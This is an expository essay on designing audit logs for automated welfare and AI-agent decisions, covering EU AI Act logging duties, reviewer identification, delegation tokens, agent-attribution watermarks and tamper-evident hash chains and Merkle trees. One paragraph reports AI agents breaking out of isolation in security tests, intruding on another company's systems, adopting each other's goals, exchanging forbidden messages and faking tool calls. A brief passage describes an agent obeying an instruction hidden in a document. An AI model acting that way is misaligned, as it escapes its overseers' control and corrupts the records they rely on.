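Nian and colleagues give a rule three possible outcomes when an auditor checks it against a record: complied with, violated, or undecidable from the record. The third outcome means that the record cannot settle the question, however carefully someone reads it. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields that a rule $\pi$ requires, $S_\pi$ the steps that could provide evidence about it, and $\widehat{F}(s)$ the fields that the record preserves about step $s$. The rule is decidable only if

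$$F_\pi \subseteq \bigcup_{s \in S_\pi} \widehat{F}(s)$$

The relevant entries must together contain every required field. If a required field is missing from all of them, the rule is undecidable, no matter how many entries there are.

The fourth welfare rule requires the times when a person opened the bank statement and when the payment stopped. Suppose the agency responds to criticism by logging more. It adds the missing entry for the draft letter, which raises coverage to 6/6, and it records times to the millisecond and every refresh of the caseworker's screen. After a year it has entries for a million approvals, but none shows whether a caseworker opened a bank statement. To record this in future cases, the agency has to add a field to the approval entry that lists which documents the caseworker opened and when.

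The software must also write something in that field when the caseworker opens nothing. An entry that reads "none opened" proves a breach, but a blank could also mean that the software failed to record what she opened. Nian and colleagues find the same ambiguity in their measure of phases, which does not distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that software may need to mark the start and end of each phase explicitly.

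They concede that the proposition is not deep. It follows almost at once from their definition of a decidable rule. That definition is slightly too strict, because a record can sometimes prove a breach without all the required fields. If the agency received the bank statement a week after the approval, for example, those two dates prove that the caseworker did not view it before approving. A tribunal can also question the caseworker or decide that 40 seconds was too short, which a mechanical check cannot do.

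The proposition also covers only rules that a machine could check. A rule that caseworkers must "properly consider" the bank statement would not qualify, and even a complete log would show only that the document was open on the caseworker's screen. But the proposition is good practical advice. Before launching a system, the record keeper can list the fields needed to check each rule and see whether the log contains them. Once a dispute begins, no analysis can recover a field that nobody recorded and that left no trace elsewhere.

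The fields a record needs depend on what its readers must find out. Mahale sets out twelve requirements for a record from which an analyst could work out which step of an AI agent's run caused the outcome. Some allow a reader to reconstruct the run, such as a run identifier and the order, type, inputs and outputs of the steps. Others allow the analyst to rerun it with one step changed, which requires a record of the source of every random choice, the software and hardware versions, and the state of any outside data when the agent read it. Designers can save the source of the random choices with no extra overhead if they plan for it, but they cannot add it afterwards. No provider has yet tried to meet the specification, and a tribunal that only wants to know whether someone viewed a bank statement would not need most of it.

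### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 12*, the AI Act's provision on logging, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must serve three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping its provider (the company that develops it or puts it on the market) monitor it after release, and helping its deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor its operation. The article does not list helping a person contest a decision as a purpose.

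Article 12 sets minimum log contents for only one class of system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. If the welfare agency were in the EU, its system would probably count as high-risk, because Annex III includes software that public authorities use to decide on benefits, but the Act doesn't prescribe specific fields for its log. The log could therefore satisfy Article 12 and still lack the information needed to check whether two of the agency's four rules were followed. Article 21 lets regulators request such logs, but their contents will depend on what the provider chose to record.

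The Act is more specific about how long records must be kept. Providers under Article 19 and deployers under Article 26(6) must keep logs for at least six months, while Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years. As Mahale points out, the description of a system may therefore be kept twenty times as long as the log of what it did. A reviewer who opens the agency's file six months after the decision might find that the agency has already lawfully deleted the log. The documentation would still explain, among other things, how the software's components feed into each other. From this the reviewer could learn how the matching software works in general, but not how it matched this claimant.

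Logs must be kept for at least six months, and financial institutions must keep them under their sector's record-keeping rules. Mahale proposes keeping logs for as long as the documentation, which is ten years. This would help with slow disputes, but keeping detailed logs about every claimant for that long would be hard to reconcile with the GDPR's limits on storing personal data, and he does not examine this conflict. A better rule would be to keep each record until the time for appeals and claims has run out, and longer if someone has brought one.

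California's law on police reports drafted with AI comes closer to this, because it requires police to keep the evidence about a report for at least as long as the report itself. A precise rule was easier to write for California's legislators, who were regulating one kind of document, than for the EU, whose AI Act covers uses as different as credit scoring and recruitment.

The EU's duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, also gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The legislature attributed the postponement to delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities. A related duty is already in force. A provider that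 has reported a serious incident must investigate it, and must not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause until it has informed the authorities. The Act does not specify what record the provider should use when investigating.

### The unfinished standards

Technical standards could supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the Act. This presumption applies only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, and Mahale found no such reference for any standard under the Act.

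The draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, was open for public comment until 20 August 2026. Mahale could not obtain the text, so he examined the Commission's request for it. Its specification for logging is 32 words long and requires the standards bodies to cover all the elements of Article 12. The Act leaves the content of logs to the standard, and the request for the standard refers back to the Act. The finished standard may still be specific, since the drafters can add detail beyond the request.

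An international project, ISO/IEC 24970, also covers logging by AI systems. Companies may use an international standard as guidance, but it does not by itself create the EU presumption. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) cites the project in a list that turns the Act's requirements into checks an assessor can carry out. For record-keeping, the assessor checks that the company has a logging system, tracks versions, can trace the origins of its models and data, and has policies for keeping and deleting records. These checks are sensible, but the welfare agency could pass all four without recording which documents its caseworkers open. The paper also attributes the duty to keep logs to Article 18, which covers documentation, and a small agency could easily confuse the two retention periods as these specialists did.

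### How people and software divided the work

Even a detailed log may describe only the software. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do what, from checks that nobody really carried out, or from mistakes that nobody repaired properly. The paper proposes a minimum set of additional entries:

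- when authority passed from the system to a person, or back;
- the role the system was supposed to have, and the role it had in practice;
- the points at which a person was supposed to check its work;
- attempts to correct a misunderstanding or an error;
- signs that the person and the system were working from the same understanding;
- who owned the final decision.

In the welfare case, the system officially proposes and the caseworker decides. If the log showed that caseworkers had accepted 9,990 of the last 10,000 proposals, most in under a minute, a reviewer might conclude that the system was in effect deciding. An entry about repairs could be equally useful. It might show that a colleague had noticed the wrong match a month earlier and corrected it on his own screen, but that the correction never reached the database.

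The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong advice its chatbot had given a passenger. These examples show what the entries would look like, but not how often ordinary logs fail because they lack them. The paper's claim that a log without such entries falls short of Article 12 is also open to doubt, and its argument is stronger as advice about evidence than as a reading of the law. The article mentions people who verify results only in its minimum list for biometric systems, so a provider could reasonably infer that other systems do not need to record them.

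*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) notes that a record of a human intervention does not show whether the person exercised real judgment or acted only as a formality. Logging more of what caseworkers do would reduce this uncertainty, but it would also place them under constant surveillance.

### Decisions spread over several agents and firms

Suppose the welfare agency no longer holds the whole record, because it rents the matching software from a supplier that uses another company's language model to draft letters. The agency now has records of the approval, the supplier has those of the match, and the model company may have those of the draft. Articles 19 and 26(6) only require each of them to keep the logs under its control, so all three could comply without any of them having the full sequence.

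Solozobov's analysis suggests that the problem is worst with AI agents that delegate work to other agents. He compares how many of six kinds of evidence four kinds of system produce without additional logging: the context of a decision, its logic, its thresholds, indicators of its quality, any human override, and its timing. Systems that apply fixed rules produce five of the six. Combinations of rules and machine learning produce three, machine learning with human review produces one, and systems of several cooperating agents produce none.

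Adding fixed rules helps an investigator more than adding a human reviewer, because a reviewer may never write down a threshold. In Solozobov's example, a fraud check gives a payment a risk score of 0.72 and lets it through because the threshold for review is 0.75. If the payment proves fraudulent and the record contains both numbers, an investigator can ask whether the score or the threshold was wrong.

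The scores come from one independent researcher's judgments about types of system, not from measurements of real ones. They also count evidence only if the system produces it without extra effort. When Solozobov gives half marks for evidence that extra logging could recover, the order stays the same, but systems of cooperating agents rise from 0 to 0.17 and machine learning with human review rises from 0.17 to 0.58. The results therefore show that keeping a good record of agents at work takes deliberate effort, not that it is impossible.

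Software cannot capture a delegated decision at a single moment, because one agent divides a task and passes the parts to others, which may divide them again. Each agent keeps its own log in its own format, and the logs may share no identifier linking them to the same decision. The instructions that authorised an action may exist only in an agent's temporary working text, which the software discards when the task ends. An investigator might then know that an agent stopped a payment, but not who told it to or under what limits.

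Solozobov and Mahale both recommend that every agent or firm attach a common identifier to its part of the work, so that somebody can later put the parts together. Solozobov also wants each agent to record the task it received, the limits it checked and what it delegated. He does not ask for the model's private reasoning, and he warns that a model's stated reasons may be false unless other evidence supports them. Mahale adds that the filed documentation should name who holds each part of the record.

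These remedies depend on cooperation. A welfare agency cannot force a large model company to release its internal logs, and Solozobov accepts that his proposal does not work where the agency lacks that power. The agency could at least keep a copy of everything it sends to its suppliers and everything it gets back. Nian and colleagues leave open how several firms, each with part of the evidence, could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing all of it.

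### Why not record everything?

One missing field can make a rule undecidable, which is a reason to record everything. The time this takes is a minor obstacle. Some of the same researchers built Aegis, a tool that intercepts an AI agent's tool calls and records the arguments, output, time and policy decision for each. In a test of 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while the language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Storage is a bigger obstacle, as Cobbe and colleagues point out, but their main objections concern the people the records describe and the people who have to read them.

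A full record of welfare decisions would contain bank statements, addresses, family circumstances and perhaps medical details. A leak could harm people who are already vulnerable, and the police or intelligence services might want access to records the agency kept for a different purpose. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. This effectively sets a maximum retention period for logs, whereas the AI Act sets a minimum. Buscemi and colleagues include this maximum in their check on retention and deletion. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records conflict with data protection. They mention selective recording, redaction and restricted access as possible answers, but do not show that the evidence would remain good enough for an audit.

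Too much material can also hide what matters. Cobbe and colleagues cite research on this "transparency paradox", in which an organisation discloses so much that outsiders understand less. The organisation may do this deliberately, to conceal an awkward fact, or because nobody considered what the reader needed. A tribunal that receives 40,000 lines of logs for one stopped payment may be no better off than one that receives a single page.

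The decidability proposition is a good argument for recording selectively, although it seems to encourage recording everything. To check the bank-statement rule, the agency needs to log only the document's reference number, the name of the person who opened it, and the time, not the statement itself. It can leave out screen refreshes and millisecond timings, which don't help check this rule, unless another rule or a likely complaint requires them. This keeps the most sensitive data out of the log and gives the tribunal less to read.

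Recording selectively is also risky, because nobody can foresee every dispute. The court reporter who noted the jury's oath in the Eleventh Circuit case could not have known that an appeal would depend on it. A keeper who recorded only what current rules required would lack the information to answer an unexpected question. One compromise, which Solozobov describes in his record format, is to keep a light record of most decisions, a fuller one for a sample, and a complete one for some. This works well for finding general faults, but less well for a person whose decision received only the light record, because the agency cannot make a fuller one after she complains.

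## How a record identifies who took part

A reviewer has to work out from the log who took part in an automated decision, and the log may not show this even if every entry has a name beside it. The welfare log in the last section linked the approval to a caseworker. Suppose the log instead gives the same name, BENEFITS-SVC, for all six events. This is a service account, an identity that programs use to log in to other systems and that belongs to no particular person. When the caseworker clicks "approve" in one program, the program passes on her instruction under the service account, and the log records only the account.

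### Four questions behind one name

A tribunal that asks who stopped the claimant's payment could mean any of four things.

| Question | Answer in the welfare case | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Who executed the action? | The payment system | Name and version of the program that carried out the instruction |
| Who authorised it? | The caseworker, if the agency had given her the power to stop payments | Her own login at the approval, and the rule that gave her the power |
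| Who reviewed it? | Possibly nobody, if she approved without checking | Which documents she opened, and when |
| Who answers for it? | The agency, before the tribunal; inside the agency, perhaps a manager | Statutes, contracts and the agency's division of duties |

The name BENEFITS-SVC helps only with the question of who executed the action, and not much even there if several programs share the account.

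With more fields, the log could also record authorisation and review. No log can settle who answers for the decision, because that depends on the law and on how organisations have divided their duties. The tribunal can hold the agency responsible as a whole, but it would then struggle to say what the agency should change. If the caseworker had no power to stop payments, the likely problem is badly set permissions, but if they had the power and only 40 seconds to use it, the likely problem is the workload.

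*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a computer security review of 89 sources by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), draws a related distinction between authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation, which establishes whether they may do what they request. BENEFITS-SVC passes authentication every time. If a trainee who may read claims but not stop payments enters the approval, the system still stops the payment, because the service account has the power to do so. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own broad powers for someone who lacks them. The log would show the service account taking an action it is permitted to take, but would not show the trainee.

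### What EU law requires for human reviewers

The AI Act requires logs to identify human reviewers only for remote biometric identification systems. That duty, in Article 12(3)(d), refers to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which bars the organisation using the system from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

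A log with two names could satisfy Article 12(3)(d) without showing that the two people had checked separately. The second person might have seen the first one's answer before responding. To rule this out, the log would need the time of each check and some indication of what each person saw on screen. The names also do not show whether either person had the required training, so a reviewer would have to check the organisation's staff files.

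*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) follows a small start-up that tried to prepare for Article 12 before it had to. The company makes AI tools for training and supporting industrial workers. Jarvers was also its AI governance officer, which gave him unusual access and a professional stake in the work succeeding. Two developers spent about 32 person-hours over two days installing Langfuse, an open-source tool that traces what a language model receives and produces. After a technical problem on the first day, the chief technology officer limited the rest of the work to one more day because a customer was waiting for a delivery.

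The tool was useful immediately. One engineer said that the team had previously relied on customers' incomplete descriptions of errors and could now trace exactly what had happened. But the log identifies users only by their customer organisation. If a supervisor at a factory checked an output, the log would show the factory but not the supervisor. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos count this as a gap under Article 12(3)(d) and say that closing it would require changes to both the login system and the logging. The provision would not bind this company, because its products are not high-risk. The gap is still instructive because the developers wanted a log for finding software faults, which seldom requires knowing who was watching. The 32 hours cover only the set-up, and one start-up's figure is not a reliable estimate of the time needed elsewhere.

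### When a reviewer really decides

Even when a record names an individual, that person may only have signed the decision. The leading European case on who actually makes an automated decision is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C‑634/21* (2023). It concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely consumers are to repay their debts. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its business partners made the decisions themselves.

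The German court that heard her case saw that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would be both obliged and able to give the woman the explanation she had a right to. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score, because it had not made a decision, and the lender could not explain it, because it did not have the information.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the CJEU's observation that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. A company therefore cannot avoid these rules merely because another organisation formally makes the final decision.

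The judgment concerned two organisations and does not determine when a caseworker inside one of them is a real decision-maker, but its reasoning suggests looking at how often the outcome follows the software. A single record cannot show this, so the welfare agency would need to store the system's proposal and the caseworker's decision separately for thousands of claims, so that someone could count the disagreements.

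A high rate of agreement is ambiguous, though, because a careful caseworker will nearly always agree with software that is nearly always right. Under the general part of Article 14, people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine proposes. To interpret the rate, a tribunal could turn these requirements into questions about the caseworker. Could she refuse a proposal without a supervisor's permission? Did she have the employer's file in front of her, or only the system's conclusion? What happened to her colleagues' targets when they took ten minutes over a claim?

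If the answers are bad, listing her as the reviewer makes the record misleading. It suggests that a person examined the claim, and it puts the blame on the most junior person involved while omitting the manager who set the pace of work. The agency could reduce this risk by recording "approved" and "examined" in separate fields, with the software filling in the second based on which documents she opened. The agency should also record who set the target.

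### Naming staff and protecting them

A caseworker has reasons to keep her name out of the file. An angry claimant might look for her at home, or a manager might use the record to rank staff by speed, which would make the reviews worse. The start-up's managers would face a milder version of this problem if they began tracking individual users at their customers' factories. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos mention a possible conflict with data privacy but do not work out how to resolve it.

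Article 5 of the GDPR, which the CJEU sets out in the SCHUFA judgment, gives reasons both to leave names out of a record and to include them. It limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, but it also makes the organisation responsible for demonstrating that it complied with the data protection rules. A name may therefore be necessary in a dispute about whether anyone reviewed a particular match, but not in a monthly report on the matching software.

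In police interviews, officers at risk may give a warrant number instead of a name. The welfare agency could adopt a similar compromise by putting a staff code in the record and keeping the list linking codes to names elsewhere. The claimant would see that the same person had approved the proposal and the letter, and the tribunal could obtain that person's name if it needed to question them. Article 12(3)(d) requires "identification" but does not explicitly require a name, so a code that reliably leads to one person may be enough. No court has yet applied the provision.

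A code protects staff less well in a small office, where a claimant who remembers a phone call may guess who CW-17 is. The agency must also stop people from sharing logins. If the agency alone keeps the list of names, it could change which person a code refers to. Depositing a copy of the list with an outside body would guard against this without publishing anything.

### Identifying the software

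A record needs to identify software at least as exactly as it identifies a caseworker, because software cannot appear as a witness. A tribunal can ask a caseworker months later what she saw on the screen, but an AI agent's run will have ended by then, and the supplier may have replaced the model that produced the letter.

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a record for agents that write computer code. The record is attached to a commit, which is a saved change to a program, and lists the agent runs that contributed to it. They also suggest using it for other work, such as a support case identified by its ticket number, so a welfare agency could attach one to a claim. The parts that bear on identity are:

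- the model that the system requested and the exact version that actually ran;
- the harness, meaning the program that runs the model and connects it to its tools, with its version;
- the tools, with their versions where known;
- the instructions and policies that the agent received;
- the earlier run that started this one, if there was one;
- the accountable owner and any human reviewers.

It is particularly sensible to record the model requested separately from the model used, because a supplier may keep the same product name while moving customers to a newer version. If the agency asked for the model by its general name in March and again in June, it might have used two different models, and a test of the June version would reveal little about a letter from March. Configuration also matters, because the same version of the matching software could treat two dates of birth as a match under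 one setting and reject them under another.

The proposal requires a record to name the harness and its version, but the models and reviewers on this list are optional. In the published example, the owner and the reviewer of a change have the same email address, which would be a poor template for a welfare agency that wants its decisions checked independently. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, a company that sells software for storing and distributing programs, and they describe a design without reporting its use in practice. They say that a digital signature on such a record shows who produced it but does not make its contents true.

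### Who gave the agent its authority

A record can identify the exact software that acted without showing on whose authority it did so. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that passes a task to a second agent, which uses an add-on from another company to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log contains the second agent's call, but doesn't show that the first agent started the task or that the system chose the add-on during the run. Under their measure of attribution, this action would count as incomplete. Some of them also built Aegis, a tool that allows, blocks or holds an agent's tool calls before they run. Its records have the same weakness, as they capture the program that made a call more reliably than the chain of instructions behind it.

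Surapani and colleagues arrange such chains in five layers: the human user, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any agents it enlists, and the tools. Authority should pass down the layers without growing. They separate this chain from a second one that traces where information came from. In the welfare case, the employer's file belongs only to the second chain. It gave the system a reason to propose stopping the payment, but the employer could not authorise anything. If an agent obeyed a sentence hidden in a document, such as "stop this claimant's payment at once", a record that mixed the two chains would make the sentence look like an instruction from the agency.

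However, their scheme fits welfare decisions imperfectly. It puts users and the people the data describes in the same top layer, and treats that layer as the source of legitimate authority. This makes sense for a personal assistant that books flights for its user, but a welfare claimant has delegated nothing to the agency's system. The system's authority comes from legislation and the officials who apply it, so the record should trace each action to one of those officials and list the claimant separately as the subject.

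In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, among other ways of making agents visible to those who oversee them. An identifier lets a reviewer connect a draft letter, a database query and an email to the same agent. By itself, it does not show who sent the agent or what the agent was allowed to do. Nian and colleagues add that the 2024 work outlined possible mechanisms without building a complete audit system.

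South and colleagues (2025) proposed delegation tokens, which are digitally signed statements of what a particular agent may do, written so that software can check them. An official at the welfare agency might issue a token that allows a drafting agent, until six o'clock, to read a single claim and write a letter, but not to send it. If the agent enlisted another agent to check the spelling, it could pass on some of these permissions but could not add to them. If either agent tried to send the letter, the mail system would check for permission to send and refuse because there was none.

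According to Nian and colleagues, the tokens cover only the moment of authorisation. A valid token would show that the drafting agent was allowed to read the claim, but not whether it did so or whether the letter reflected the claim's contents. The log might show both of these without showing that the agent had permission. The agency therefore needs to store the token with the log entries for the actions taken under it, preferably under a shared identifier.

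Neither idea has become routine. In a review running to mid-2026, Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace every important action to a human, keep it within what that human had delegated, and contest it afterwards. Kainan and Hershman, writing in October 2026, say that no widely adopted standard yet covers the origins of agents' work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is working on agent identity.

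A serious incident in July 2026 showed how hard it can be to establish on whose authority an agent acted. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models bypassed controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Kainan and Hershman, OpenAI reported that agents had adopted one another's goals. An independent review found about 1,200 agents exchanging messages they were not supposed to share, and faked tool calls in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. An identifier on every agent would have helped investigators sort the messages. But an agent that adopts another agent's goal has received no authority from anyone, and a faked tool call can add to the transcript an action that never took place.

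### Recovering authorship after the labels are gone

Labels naming the agents that wrote a text are often lost when somebody copies it into an email or a report, because they stay on a server. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a way to recover those names from the text alone.

Their method has to be in place before the agents write anything. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it chooses each from a range of likely candidates. The method gives every agent a secret key, which slightly shifts these choices in a pattern that depends on the key and the preceding words. No single word gives the agent away, but a long passage fits its key better than the others. An auditor who holds all the keys calculates how well each token $j$ fits the key of agent $a$, written $x_j(a)$, and averages this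 over a window of $w$ tokens:

$$f(t,a) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t}^{t+w-1} x_j(a)$$

The auditor looks for places where the gap in fit between the best-fitting agent and the runner-up changes, divides the text there, and assigns each passage to the agent that fits it best. The shifts did not significantly affect how well a small model solved arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

In nine settings, with four to six agents working in different arrangements, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two general language models that had to guess from the text alone stayed below 33%, not far above chance. Older marking methods, adapted for comparison, did much better than the language models but worse than the new method in every setting. The new method still attributes 13 to 18 tokens in every hundred to the wrong agent. In a 300-token letter, that is about 40 to 55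 tokens, which could include the entire sentence that the claimant disputes.

Finding the agent responsible for a failure is harder than finding who wrote what. To study this, the researchers used transcripts of failed tasks in which the responsible agent was already known. They removed every agent's name, recovered the names with their method, and applied three existing procedures for finding the agent at fault. The procedures identified the right agent in 21.5 to 24.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 4.2 per cent without the recovered names. The low baseline is partly a result of the test's design, since a procedure can hardly identify the right agent when the transcript contains no names. With the original names intact, the same procedures were right in only 33 to 54 per cent of cases, so much of the difficulty lies in judging fault and would remain even if the names were recovered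 perfectly.

A method that identifies the wrong agent more than three-quarters of the time cannot support a finding against the company that supplied that agent. The token results are much stronger, but they depend on conditions that may not hold in a dispute. Nian and colleagues assume that all the agents cooperate, and they exclude forgery from their tests. They also report that heavy rewriting erodes the signal, so a caseworker who thoroughly edits a letter might erase it. If she types a new paragraph herself, the method could attribute it to whichever agent fits best, unless the auditor sets a minimum score.

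Anyone who has an agent's key can produce text that carries that agent's signal. If the welfare agency held all the keys and accused its supplier's agent of writing a false sentence, the supplier could reply that the agency had generated the sentence itself. The evidence would be more credible if an independent party held the keys, and the supplier would not have to disclose its internal logs for the check. Even then, the tribunal would do better to treat the result as grounds for ordering the supplier to produce those logs than as a substitute for them.

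## How records are protected from alteration

If the supplier or the agency hands over its logs, the tribunal has to decide whether they have changed since the day of the decision. The agency's staff can edit the database that holds the welfare log. Cryptographers have worked for almost thirty years on protecting records that their keepers might want to change. Most of their methods require few resources, but each protects against only certain people.

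### Integrity, truth and completeness

A record has integrity if nobody has changed, cut or reordered it since the software wrote it. Suppose the welfare log contains the entry "approved 10:32, CW-17". If a colleague was using CW-17's login, the entry is false, and protecting it from alteration will not correct it. Nor will protection add the log's missing entry for the draft letter. An honest agency may keep a true and complete log without protecting it, but a tribunal cannot then tell that agency from a dishonest one.

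Most protection is tamper-evident, meaning it reveals changes but does not prevent them. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) consider it impractical to stop a dishonest keeper from destroying or altering digital records in its custody, so they try to guarantee that someone can detect the tampering.

### Restricted access and append-only storage

The simplest protection is to limit who may edit the log. The agency could let caseworkers read entries but not change them. However, an administrator has to maintain the database and can usually edit anything in it. In a dispute, the administrator may work for the managers whose conduct is in question.

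Append-only storage accepts new entries but does not allow old ones to be changed or deleted. This prevents accidental changes and stops most staff from tampering. But if software enforces the rule, whoever controls the machine can switch the rule off, edit an entry and switch it on again. The log would show no sign of the edit, so an outsider would have to take the agency's word that this had not happened.

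Nian and colleagues place append-only storage at level 1 of their integrity scale. Level 2 links the entries with hashes, and level 3 adds digital signatures. Only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any cryptographic protection.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length that works like a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters whether the input is one word or a whole archive. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, but moving a comma changes it completely. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

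If the agency stored a separate fingerprint for each entry, a checker could detect an edited entry but not a missing one. A hash chain solves this by including the previous fingerprint in the calculation of the next. If $e_i$ is entry number $i$ and $h_i$ its fingerprint, then

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

where $H$ is the hash function. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every entry up to that point.

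SHA-256 is impractical to compute by hand, so this example uses a simpler calculation in which a number stands for the text of each entry. Each fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the entry's number and keeping the last three digits. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so the chain starts from a fixed value, here 100. The table shows the first four entries in the welfare log. The last column shows what happens if somebody later changes the date in the inference entry, which changes its number from 385 to 386.

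| Entry | Number for its text | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| File match | 412 | 112 | 112 |
| Inference | 385, changed to 386 | 169 | 170 |
| Proposal | 276 | 459 | 466 |
| Approval | 640 | 853 | 902 |

If the editor changes the date but leaves the stored fingerprints unchanged, a checker who repeats the calculation gets 170 for the second entry, finds 169 in the log and knows where the problem is. If the editor corrects that fingerprint too, the third one no longer matches. Deleting or swapping entries in the middle breaks the chain in the same way. The toy function is far too weak for real use, since anyone could invent another entry with the number 385.

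Even a strong hash function cannot stop the editor from recalculating every fingerprint from the changed entry onwards. The last column shows the resulting chain, which is consistent, so a checker who had never seen the number 853 would accept it. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), a design for securing AI agents, reports that adding one link takes less than 15 microseconds on an ordinary computer, so a keeper could rebuild a chain of a million entries in about 15 seconds.

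### Digital signatures

The signer computes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this text. If the agency signs every link, an intruder who can edit the database but lacks the key can no longer rebuild the chain, and the agency cannot later deny having signed the log.

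An agency that holds the signing key can still change the date, recalculate the fingerprints and sign them again. At the speed measured in *Authenticated Workflows*, about 102 microseconds per signature, signing a million entries again would take less than two minutes.

Records are harder to alter when different people hold the signing keys. If a caseworker signs her approval with a key that only she controls, her managers cannot change it without her help. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides which tools an AI agent may use, keeps its keys and log on a separate machine from the agent. This protects the log from a misbehaving agent, but not from the organisation that runs both machines.

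Forward integrity, a term from Bellare and Yee (1997), means that an intruder who steals the current key cannot use it to forge earlier entries. To provide this protection, the logging machine can regularly derive a new key from the old one with a calculation that nobody can reverse, then destroy the old key. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that needs little computation and also stops the intruder from reading earlier entries.

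Forward integrity is designed for a machine that is run honestly until an attacker breaks in. Crosby and Wallach assume instead that the organisation writing and signing the log may be dishonest from the start. Their assumption fits the welfare case better, because the claimant is worried that the agency, rather than an intruder, will alter the record.

The integrity scale also has this weakness. It ranks a log that the agency signs with its own key (level 3) above an unsigned chain (level 2), even though the agency can rewrite the entire signed log but cannot secretly rewrite the chain if an outsider knows the latest fingerprint. Signing entries individually, without linking them, is even worse in one respect, because the signature reveals an edit but does not prevent deletion, as Kainan and Hershman note about their own signed records.

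### Merkle trees

An outsider can't make much use of a fingerprint unless the agency has a convenient way to show that a particular entry is part of the log. With a chain, a checker has to work through the later entries, or at least their fingerprints, until reaching the fingerprint the outsider holds. For a large agency, that could mean going through millions of entries about other people.

A Merkle tree is more efficient. The software hashes each entry to produce a fingerprint, then joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until one fingerprint, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root.

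Take the four welfare entries again. To prove that the inference belongs to the tree, the agency supplies the entry itself, the fingerprint of the file match, and the joint fingerprint of the proposal and the approval. The checker hashes the inference, combines the result with the first fingerprint and then combines that with the second. If the final result equals the root, the entry was in the log. Four entries needed two supplied fingerprints. Eight would need three, because each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one fingerprint to the proof. Since

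$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

a balanced tree of 1,048,576 entries has 20 levels above the entries, and the proof contains 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes. The claimant's lawyer could check the entry about her without receiving a single line about another claimant.

For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a proof of about 3 kilobytes, while a classic hash chain might need 800 megabytes. In 2009, the prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core. Signing took up most of the work, and the rate rose to 10,500 events a second when another machine did it.

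The paper's main contribution, the history tree, also lets a keeper prove that a new version of the log agrees with an old one. Suppose an auditor has a root from Monday, when the log had three entries, and another from Friday, when it had seven. The keeper sends five fingerprints: one for entries 1 and 2 together, one each for entries 3 and 4, one for entries 5 and 6 together, and one for entry 7. The auditor rebuilds Monday's root from the fingerprints for entries 1 to 3, and Friday's root from all five. If both match, Friday's log still contains Monday's three entries unchanged. The auditor can check this without reading any of them.

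### Leaving a fingerprint with an outsider

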